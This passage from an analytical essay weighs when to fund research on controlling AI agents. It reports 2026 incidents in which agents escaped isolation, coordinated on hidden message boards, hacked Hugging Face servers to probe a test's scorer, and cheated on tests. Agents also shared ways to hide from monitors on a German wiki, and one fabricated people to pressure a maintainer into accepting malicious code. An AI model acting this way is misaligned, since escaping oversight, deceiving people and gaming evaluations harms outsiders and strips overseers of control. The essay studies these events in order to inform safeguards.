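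Weak attempts to draw out a model's abilities also make it look safer than it is. In its log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its earlier tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged a serious underestimate unlikely. But the number of attempts alone can make a large difference, as it did in RepliBench, which allowed ten tries per task.

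A test can also leave out something that would help the agent in the real world. Most replication tests so far have given the task to a single agent. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym agents to work alone too, but they found one another. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

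### False alarms

Tests can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. The easy targets and explicit orders in Palisade's and Anthropic's replication trials could both have this effect.

A test may also lack the safeguards that a company builds into its products. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks the surrounding computers while taking ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A business that uses ChatGPT therefore has little reason to expect the model to attack its computers. The result is less reassuring for OpenAI's own research computers, where the models ran without those protections, and for open-weight models, whose users decide which protections to keep.

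An invented example shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. A flagged model is then dangerous 47% of the time, and a model that passes is dangerous 2.4% of the time. If half the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well, a flagged model is dangerous 31% of the time, and a model that passes is dangerous 6.9% of the time, almost three times as often as before. Nobody could detect this change from the test results alone.

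### A realistic test that reached real people

Testers can reduce both kinds of error by making tests more realistic, but AISI's *Incident Report* describes a risk of doing so. AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models, so it gave agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It then ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

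In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within about an hour. They relied on general security monitoring because AISI had built no real-time monitoring for the test itself. The public learned of the incident about a week later, when eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) and other articles reported it.

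The realism produced a warning that a closed simulation might have missed. AISI says it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But even though the agent had an open internet connection, AISI cannot say when it understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the maintainer was a character in a game, the incident is weaker evidence of bad intentions, although the malicious code would have done the same damage.

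Mistakes in the test also contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI is now building monitoring that can block an action during a test, as well as finer controls on internet access. These measures protect outsiders, but repeated blocked connections give an agent another clue that its surroundings are artificial. Tests that are both realistic and safe will probably need elaborate simulations and people to watch them, both of which cost money.

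### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop the break-in. On 12 May, during training, an agent that OpenAI meant to keep isolated left a note for other agents on an internal software service. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the service as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. Engineers rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made another. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not understand how much the agents had been communicating.

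The attack on Hugging Face's own systems began on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the new board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The board carried more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

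The agents were trying to pass a test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of these, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how answers were found, so the attack gained them nothing. Knowing they were in a test made these agents more dangerous to outsiders, whereas people usually worry that a model which recognises a test will behave better than it otherwise would.

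Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that breaking into the company's servers was unethical. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' motives comes from a narrow inquiry. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. Their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. The investigators took no payment, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and consider the exercise an excellent precedent. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, was among the critics quoted in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). He objected that OpenAI had complete discretion over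 the investigators' access, and that such groups have to stay on good terms with the company to keep it.

OpenAI could still end the incident by stopping the runs, and it did not involve the kind of replication the second threshold requires. It is relevant to when control research should be funded because it tested whether a well-funded company would notice and understand early signs. Staff saw signs more than six weeks before the attack but did not act on them in time.

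### The German wiki

The third incident stayed out of the news for more than three months. Willison, a software developer and blogger, dates its start to 24 May, when agents began posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers. On 2 June a moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. On 16 June the activity surged, with about 13,000 edits in the following week. It stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July.

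The agents were using the site to trade ways of cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. When the moderator deleted pages, the agents made backups. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Seetharaman and Satter first reported the story for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, and OpenAI confirmed it afterwards.

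The date when OpenAI found out is disputed. Seetharaman and Satter's sources say officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. The researchers saw signs that people linked to OpenAI had visited the wiki shortly before the activity stopped, and infer that employees discovered the agents and shut them down. If that happened on 22 June, more than ten weeks passed before the public heard. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity, and denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

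Nolan reports that no US law requires the company to disclose such incidents, so its silence may have been legal there. The European Union's AI Act, however, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. The list of known cases is probably incomplete, since volunteers kept finding more sites where rogue agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

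| Incident | Activity on outside systems | Scale | When the operator noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Main attack 11–13 July | About 700 agents; 41 servers | 19 July, though staff saw related activity in late May | Intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | 28 July | By 5 August |
| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | More than 15,000 edits | Disputed, possibly by 22 June | 4 September |

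These delays are short by government standards but long relative to the pace of AI progress. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, 106 days after the first agent left a note. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about two-thirds in 106 days, so the agents were already out of date when the public read the account.

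### Whether the warnings changed anything

OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", a term people in AI policy use for an event that reveals a danger before it causes the most harm. A warning shot leads to effective action only if it comes early enough and alarms people who weren't already worried, which is easier if it is sudden and unexpected. The public also has to connect it with AI and respond by wanting limits on AI rather than more AI for defence. Finally, somebody needs to have a workable response ready.

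AI's role in the 2026 incidents is beyond doubt because the agents left written records of their reasoning. Such clear evidence is unusual. For example, investigators might never trace a pandemic to an AI model that helped someone start it.

The incidents made less of an impression outside the field, probably because nobody's daily life changed. In 2021, a criminal attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States, and the White House became involved. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine a few years earlier had shown more technical skill, but the blackouts lasted only hours and made little lasting impression on people other than security specialists. The Hugging Face break-in is more like the Ukrainian case because it was technically remarkable and most people never noticed it.

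The incidents were also easy to explain away. Seetharaman and Satter write that people have often played down such misconduct as a by-product of tests of hacking skills. The wiki episode fits that explanation less well, and a security researcher they quote saw it as a sign that rogue behaviour may extend beyond such tests.

Whether the warning came early enough depends on how long the response takes. A funder who heard about Hugging Face on 21 July 2026 and needed a year to approve a budget would start paying in July 2027. With the 36-month lead time assumed earlier, the safeguard would be ready in July 2030. That is soon enough if defenders can remove copies faster than they appear until then. If small replicators become hard to shut down in mid-2027, the safeguard would be three years late.

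OpenAI itself responded much faster. It paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and isolated its test environments more strictly. It also extended its monitoring of the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, to all tool-using training and tests of its stronger models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity.

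This speed counts in favour of waiting, but OpenAI could move quickly because it had already built the monitors. It was using them on many training runs but had not switched them on for the tests that went wrong. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The problem here was the failure to use a known safeguard, as Casper and Mindermann's remark about preventable incidents would suggest. A company that still had to invent the monitor would have needed far longer than five weeks.

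The fix may not last either. In late August OpenAI was still delaying its new model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, but it unveiled the model about a week later. Nolan reports that in OpenAI's evaluations, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. OpenAI was therefore relying more on this safeguard just as its newest model weakened it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also cites researchers who doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

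Governments reacted mostly through courts and declarations. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The same month, the UN secretary-general called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, and the British prime minister urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to share alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines. It is unclear how much the summer's incidents had to do with these calls.

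None of these steps would by itself fund research into stopping agents that run outside a company's own computers. The closest is the extra £120 million for AISI that Britain announced in October, which the incidents may or may not have prompted.

### When each warning becomes old news

A more pessimistic view is that each warning makes the next one less striking, because people get used to a danger that grows in steps. For example, OpenAI responded to the wiki story by calling it an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed. AISI describes a related lapse, in which it had considered open internet access for agents an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

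Even an enormous shock may not be enough to make governments prepare for another. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, and governments have since put in place surprisingly little of the protection available against another pandemic.

On the other hand, familiarity also helps people recognise similar incidents. Volunteers found more sites within hours of the wiki report, and in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. A long series of incidents might persuade a finance ministry that a single one could not. But a series takes time to build up, and Krueger warns that the next incident will involve smarter AI.

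### How Anthropic's replication threshold disappeared

A company could guard against this drift by deciding in advance which test results would require it to act. Anthropic did this for replication in 2023, when the first version of its safety policy made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer has a threshold for replication, though it sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Anthropic's summaries of the three updates since then do not mention restoring the replication threshold.

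The decisive change came earlier, in October 2024, when Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation without automatically requiring stricter safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but no longer believed that replication, at the levels it had first considered, required the stricter standard. The checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. In the May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), replication appears beside the checkpoint only as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention.

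Anthropic (2026) gives general reasons for the February rewrite but none specific to replication. Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether a model had passed one. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and Anthropic did not think it could meet the strictest requirements alone.

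Tests of autonomy have a similar problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer measure further progress. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automated research.

Anthropic kept studying the danger. One of its risk reports still lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the company's control, together with autonomous operation as a pathway to harm. Zhou and Freeman's warning about household devices also came from Anthropic, eight months after the rewrite.

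Outside opinion on the new policy is mixed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were rather negative about it at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would break. They also report an argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Their main worries are that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the new system still largely leaves Anthropic to grade itself.

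A funder should be wary of tying a decision to a threshold that somebody else controls. Anyone who planned in 2023 to act when Anthropic declared its replication threshold crossed can no longer rely on that announcement, because Anthropic dropped the threshold in October 2024.

### Agreeing on signs and responses beforehand

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed agreeing on indicators in advance, so that nobody has to argue during a crisis about what counts as a warning. If OpenAI had automatically paused any run in which isolated agents made unauthorised contact, it would have stopped the activity when the contact was observed in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Such a rule would also have caused some unnecessary pauses.

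Anthropic's experience suggests that good indicators are hard to write. Test scores become ambiguous near a threshold, and a company may hurt itself by reporting them honestly. Observable events, such as agents restoring a message board after engineers have wiped it, are harder to dispute. They are useful only if outsiders hear of them, so Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, wants disclosure laws to cover such incidents. Krueger would add dozens of fully independent investigators with as much time and access as they need.

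An indicator for when to start funding research has to trip much earlier than one for when to stop a run. Suppose agents become hard to shut down when they can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and a safeguard takes 36 months to develop. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every eight months, the indicator has to trip at about seven hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the threshold falls to about 48 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in March 2026. On these assumptions, an indicator set early enough to be useful would have tripped before the Hugging Face incident.

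RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed preparing for emergencies to address the delay between noticing a danger and acting on it. At OpenAI, different groups of staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and July but did not stop the agents. Clear rules about who must be told of a warning and who can stop a run might have prevented the break-in without any new technology. OpenAI has since adopted such rules.

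Preparation is harder for agents whose copies run in several countries, because no single company can stop them all. Governments would have to decide in advance who contacts the hosting firms and model providers, and who may order a shutdown. They could rehearse this inexpensively and learn which safeguards do not exist yet, but those safeguards would still take years to develop.

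## Why research done in haste buys less

A funder who waits for a warning has less time than one who starts early, and more money can only partly make up for that. Some steps between a grant and a working safeguard take about as long whatever the budget, and speeding up the others gets steadily more expensive.

### What money cannot speed up

The examples so far have used a lead time of 36 months. Nobody has measured the real figure for control safeguards, but it includes more than research time. Suppose a funder takes six months to approve a budget and choose grantees, the teams spend three months hiring and 18 months on research, and companies need nine months to test and install the result. If extra money doubles the speed of the research, the lead time falls from 36 months to 27. Even if the research took no time, the lead time would be 18 months.

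Training researchers requires time and teachers. A doctorate usually takes four to six years. An experienced security engineer can move into control research much faster, but still has to learn from someone who knows the field, and a young field has few such people.

Experiments have to run in sequence when each depends on the result of the one before. Suppose one team builds a monitor, a second team finds a way around it, the first team repairs it, and the second tries again. If each round takes three months, four rounds take a year, whether the project employs ten people or a thousand. More teams could usefully test other monitors in the meantime, but that wouldn't shorten the sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No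 number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

Companies then have to adopt the safeguard, and they will want to check that it doesn't slow their products down or block ordinary customers. A small business has to wait for its suppliers, so the bakery's agent would get a better monitor only when the firm that sells the software installed one. A public body that wants to buy the safeguard usually has to publish its requirements, give bidders time to respond and then give losing bidders time to object.

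Law tends to be slower still. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, although vaccines normally take many years. Governments sped up the process partly by paying for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. But the scientists also drew on decades of earlier research, including work on related coronaviruses. The vaccines are therefore evidence that a crash programme can succeed and that earlier research helps it do so.

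### The cost of squeezing four years into one

Economists have a simple model for the part of the work that money can hurry:

*progress per year = (number of researchers)^power*

If the power is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much because they get in each other's way, for instance by duplicating work or waiting for the same results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

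If yearly progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers (a power of 0.5), 100 researchers make 10 units a year, or 40 in four years. Making 40 units in one year takes 1,600 researchers. The fast team therefore uses 1,600 person-years to make the same progress, four times the slow team's 400.

To finish *k* times sooner, a team must progress *k* times as fast, which takes *k*^(1/power) times as many people. They work for 1/*k* of the time, so the total cost rises by a factor of *k*^(1/power − 1). With a power of 0.75, finishing four times sooner takes 635 people and costs only about 1.6 times as much.

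The rule also applies to a fixed budget. If a funder can afford 400 person-years, using them all in one year yields 20 units of progress with a power of 0.5, half of what the funder would get by spreading them evenly over four years. With a power of 0.75, the one-year effort yields 71% as much as the four-year one.

Research often becomes harder as a field advances, because people solve the easy problems first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This trend doesn't change the cost of haste, because slow and fast teams have to solve the same problems.

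Hiring 1,600 people would also be difficult. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Very few employers have ever grown as fast as those companies, or paid as well. Even at that pace, a team of 100 would need between two and a half and four years to reach 1,600, so the one-year programme would be impossible. If the team started work at once and grew at the same pace, it would finish the four years' work in 2.1 to 2.5 years, assuming a power of 0.5, and would use roughly 680 to 840 person-years instead of 400.

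### Evidence on the power

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the fuller equation from which the simple model comes:

*growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ*

*A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort, λ is the power, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and θ is a constant. Estimating λ requires good measures of both effort and the resulting progress, and economists usually have neither. Erdil and colleagues found that the data often cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra effort makes no difference. They attribute this to the data, since nobody seriously believes that research has no effect.

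Crowding is also hard to distinguish from ideas getting harder to find, because both make a growing number of researchers look less productive. Bloom and colleagues assumed a power of 1 and estimated β at 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a power of 0.75 and lowers β to 2.4 to fit the same history, and the historical totals don't show which pair is right.

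The broadest evidence points to a much lower power. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of many earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2. At that power, squeezing four years of research into one would cost 256 times as much. But the estimates tended to be higher when researchers measured effort by labour, which is what matters here, and there were some signs of publication bias. Averages across whole economies may also be a poor guide to a small field where many good questions have nobody working on them.

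People who model AI research mostly choose a value by judgment. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 0.6, and a footnote says that its authors know of no good evidence for the number. They then halve it to 0.3, because they attribute only half of software progress to thinking by people or AI systems and the rest to computing power for experiments. Much control research also depends on experiments, so a funder who hires more people without giving them more computing power should expect the lower figure, and would pay about 25 times as much to get the same work done in a quarter of the time.

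Experiments with AI agents measure crowding more directly, because researchers can run the same project with different numbers of workers. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working separately achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement of about 100 agents. Agents working in teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score in teams and 0.64% when working separately.

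*AIRA_2* (2026) reports a result that counts against the idea that hurried research achieves less. Its agents entered 30 machine-learning competitions, either as eight workers who shared their results or as a single worker with eight times as long. With the same total computing, the eight workers scored slightly better, by about three percentile points after 24 hours of chip time and 7.5 after 144. When the eight didn't share results, they reached the single worker's level sooner but didn't surpass it. Workers who share results can evidently do the same research in an eighth of the time without doing worse, at least on well-defined problems with an automatic score and when they need no time to read each other's notes.

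Researchers need time to catch up with what others have found. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which each researcher is either advancing the field or catching up. A larger community moves the field faster, but everyone also spends more time catching up, so each additional person speeds it up by less. The model also suggests that only about the square root of the number of researchers are at the front of the field at any time. That would be 10 people in a field of 100 and 40 in a field of 1,600.

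The power may also change as a team grows. Trammell objects that the usual model allows any rate of progress, given enough researchers. With a power of 0.5, about 213 million researchers could finish the four years' work in a day, which is absurd. Trammell proposes that the tools for dividing and recombining work limit how many people (or AI agents) can usefully work at once. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, but adds that the question has barely been studied. Cunningham and colleagues also avoid assuming that such powers stay constant.

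| Power | Basis | Researchers needed to do in one year what 100 do in four | Cost compared with the slow programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumed by Bloom and colleagues | 400 | the same |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 635 | 1.6 times |
| 0.6 | Forethought, if computing grows too | about 1,000 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | Worked example | 1,600 | 4 times |
| 0.3 | Forethought, if computing doesn't grow | about 10,200 | 25 times |
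| 0.2 | Average found by Sequeira and Neves | 102,400 | 256 times |

The bottom rows are unrealistic because the world does not have 100,000 people who could do control research. So if the power is low, a funder who starts three years late cannot catch up, however much they spend. A range of 0.3 to 0.75 seems fair for a young field. The fourfold squeeze raises the cost by 60% at a power of 0.75 and multiplies it by 25 at 0.3.

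### Ord's reasons for working early and late

Even if rushed research buys less, a funder shouldn't necessarily start now, because early research may turn out to address the wrong problem. Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* sets out both considerations for work on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Ord's main reason for doing research later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one part of AI safety may learn that another part mattered more, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools make the work easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

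Ord gave four reasons for working early. Work that changes a field's direction is worth more before people have gone far in the wrong one. Improving one's own skills or an organisation brings benefits for longer if it happens sooner. Some work increases how much work others do later, and Ord suggested that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later labour. Finally, some research has "serial depth", meaning that people have to complete its stages in order, like the floors of a skyscraper. He was least certain about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

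Ord concluded that people should first build up skills, money and support, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real or makes the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a later addition to the essay that strengthens the argument for early research. If a danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each additional person makes more difference. Early research therefore hedges against the scenario in which the world is least prepared.

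If Ord's figure is right and early research is worth a tenth as much as late research, each useful result costs ten times as much early on. Waiting and then squeezing four years of research into one costs four times as much with a power of 0.5, so waiting is still cheaper. With a power of 0.3 it costs 25 times as much, so starting early is cheaper. More generally, if late research always addresses the right problem, early research is cheaper per useful result when its chance of addressing the right problem is above 63% with a power of 0.75, 25% with 0.5 and 4% with 0.3.

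But Ord was writing about timescales of decades. In the survey he relied on, the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, and the most eminent researchers said 2050. A control researcher today is preparing for agents that may be a few years away and will probably resemble existing agents more closely than they resemble anything from 2014. Nearsightedness should therefore reduce the value of early work much less now. Early funding for control research would also pay for some of what Ord wanted people to do first, such as training researchers.

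### How fast a fund should spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) turned considerations like these into a model that gives a spending rate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the model, a single charitable funder with about $4 billion wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well but doesn't know when it will arrive.

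Each year the funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The investments grow by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5%. Research output scales with the year's spending raised to the power of 0.3, so doubling the spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. For influence, the exponent is 0.2. Old research loses about 3% of its value a year. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of less than three years, and costs more as competitors arrive. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle and little at either end.

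The best spending rate for the rest of the decade came out between 5% and 35% of the fund each year, when funders were actually spending at most 3%. It depended mainly on the date:

| Median date for AGI | Best yearly spending, 2022–2030 | Gain over spending 4% a year, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25–35% | 39% |
| 2040 | about 8–18% | 15% |
| 2050 | about 5–15% | 12% |

The ranges cover easy, medium and hard versions of the safety problem. The gain is the increase in the chance of success, with later years counting slightly less.

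Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if a "fire alarm" sounds shortly before AGI arrives. In their model, the alarm greatly improved the outcome, but the best plan was to spend faster beforehand rather than save money for the alarm. This is probably because they expected money to achieve very little in the rush that followed. They set the exponent on research spending after the alarm at 0.05, so ten times the money would buy only 12% more research, and they assumed that the rush would go better if more research already existed.

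That 0.05 is a guess, like most of the model's roughly 40 adjustable numbers. Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In a later version that allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it largely ignores research by people the funder doesn't pay.

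The $4 billion estimate soon went out of date, because more than half of the wealth behind it was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after the paper appeared. According to the model, a funder with less money, or whose money grows more slowly, would do better to save more. But AI has since advanced fast enough that the 2030 row is probably the most relevant one, which is a reason to save less.

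The model fits a foundation with an endowment better than a government. A government usually cannot invest unspent research money in shares, so it gives up less by spending early.

### Steering a technology that nobody yet understands

Governments have met this problem with many technologies. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

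AI agents are still near the beginning of this process. Companies are only now building payment systems for agents, and a few engineers can add a spending cap to one. Adding a cap will be much harder once millions of businesses have agents that rely on paying without one. But anyone who chose the cap today would be guessing, and a badly chosen cap could also become hard to remove. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong.

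The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out part of the reason in 1974, in a paper about preserving natural areas. Suppose a dam would bring benefits of $100 million but flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth nothing or $180 million to future visitors. On average the valley is worth $90 million, so building now gains $10 million. If the government waits a year and learns which value is right, it builds only when the valley is worthless. Even if the delay cuts the dam's benefits to $80 million, waiting gains $40 million on average. The extra $30 million is the value of keeping the option open, and it exists because flooding the valley would be hard to reverse.

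Agents that nobody can shut down resemble the flooded valley, except that the government in the example can keep the valley by doing nothing. Agents will go on improving whatever a funder of control research does, so the funder can keep the option of stopping them only by having a safeguard ready. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to pay for safeguards early, even if they may never be needed.

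Research spending is irreversible too. If a funder spends $100 million on monitors for a kind of agent that nobody ends up building, it can't get the money back, and by Arrow and Fisher's reasoning it should have waited until more was known. Anyone who uses irreversibility to argue for early funding has to count both losses. The money is usually the smaller loss, and some of its value remains because the people it trained can move to another project.

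A funder who starts early can also risk less money. If progress scales with team size to the power of 0.5, a team of 25 makes half as much progress as a team of 100, at a quarter of the cost. The first researchers in a field add the most progress per dollar, and a small programme gives the funder time to find out what is worth expanding. The strongest case for early money is therefore a case for a modest start rather than a crash programme today.

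### Fund now or wait for a warning

A decision table can combine these considerations and show what the choice depends on. As an invented example, suppose that control research costs $100 million if it takes an unhurried three years, and that hard-to-stop agents arrive in either three years or eight.

If the funder starts now and the agents arrive in three years, the safeguard is ready and the total cost is $100 million. If they arrive in eight years, the safeguard needs a $50 million update.

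If the funder waits and the agents arrive early, the warning comes one year before they do. The funder can then spend faster to shorten the research from three years to two, which costs $150 million if research speed scales with spending to the power of 0.5. The safeguard is still a year late, and the agents do $1 billion of harm in that year. If the agents arrive in eight years, the warning comes early enough to do the research at normal speed for $100 million.

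| Total cost | Agents arrive in three years | Agents arrive in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Fund now | $100 million | $150 million |
| Wait for a warning | $1,150 million | $100 million |

Waiting saves $50 million if the agents arrive late but costs an extra $1,050 million if they arrive early. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the two choices cost the same on average when 50 × (1 − *p*) = 1,050 × *p*, so *p* is about 4.5%. At 10%, funding now costs $145 million on average and waiting costs $205 million. At 2%, funding now costs $149 million and waiting costs $121 million, so waiting is better.

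The tipping point moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

- If the year of harm costs $100 million instead of $1 billion, funding now is better only when early arrival has a probability above 25%.
- If money could hurry every step, the funder could finish within the one-year warning for $300 million and prevent all the harm. The tipping point is then 20%.
- With a power of 0.75 as well, the hurried programme costs only $144 million, and the tipping point rises to 53%.

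A funder who thinks crash programmes work well can therefore reasonably wait, even if early arrival is quite likely. But if a funder expects the safeguard to be late and the harm to be large, even a small chance of early arrival justifies starting. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. On that view, it would be hard to defend a probability below 4.5% for the next three years, though a computer security specialist might expect agents that nobody can stop to arrive much later.

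The table favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the warning always comes and that the funder acts on it at once. If the funder in the late case has more than about a 5% chance of missing the warning and paying the same $1,150 million, waiting costs more than $150 million on average even when the agents arrive late, so funding now is better whenever they arrive.

The calculation also favours funding now because it assumes that early research always produces a safeguard that works. Suppose the safeguard works only half the time when the agents arrive early, and when it fails the funder must also pay for the hurried programme and suffer the harm. The likelihood of early arrival needed to justify funding now then rises from 4.5% to 9.5%. If the safeguard works one time in ten, early arrival has to be at least 77% likely. If it works less than about one time in 11, starting now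 is the worse choice even for a funder who is certain that the agents will arrive in three years.

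## Whether control research done now will still be useful

Funding control research early is worthwhile only if the research still works when dangerous agents arrive. Some critics of early funding expect today's methods to be obsolete by then, or expect AI to do the research far more cheaply. Others think control is the wrong thing to fund at any time.

### Methods that may not outlast today's agents

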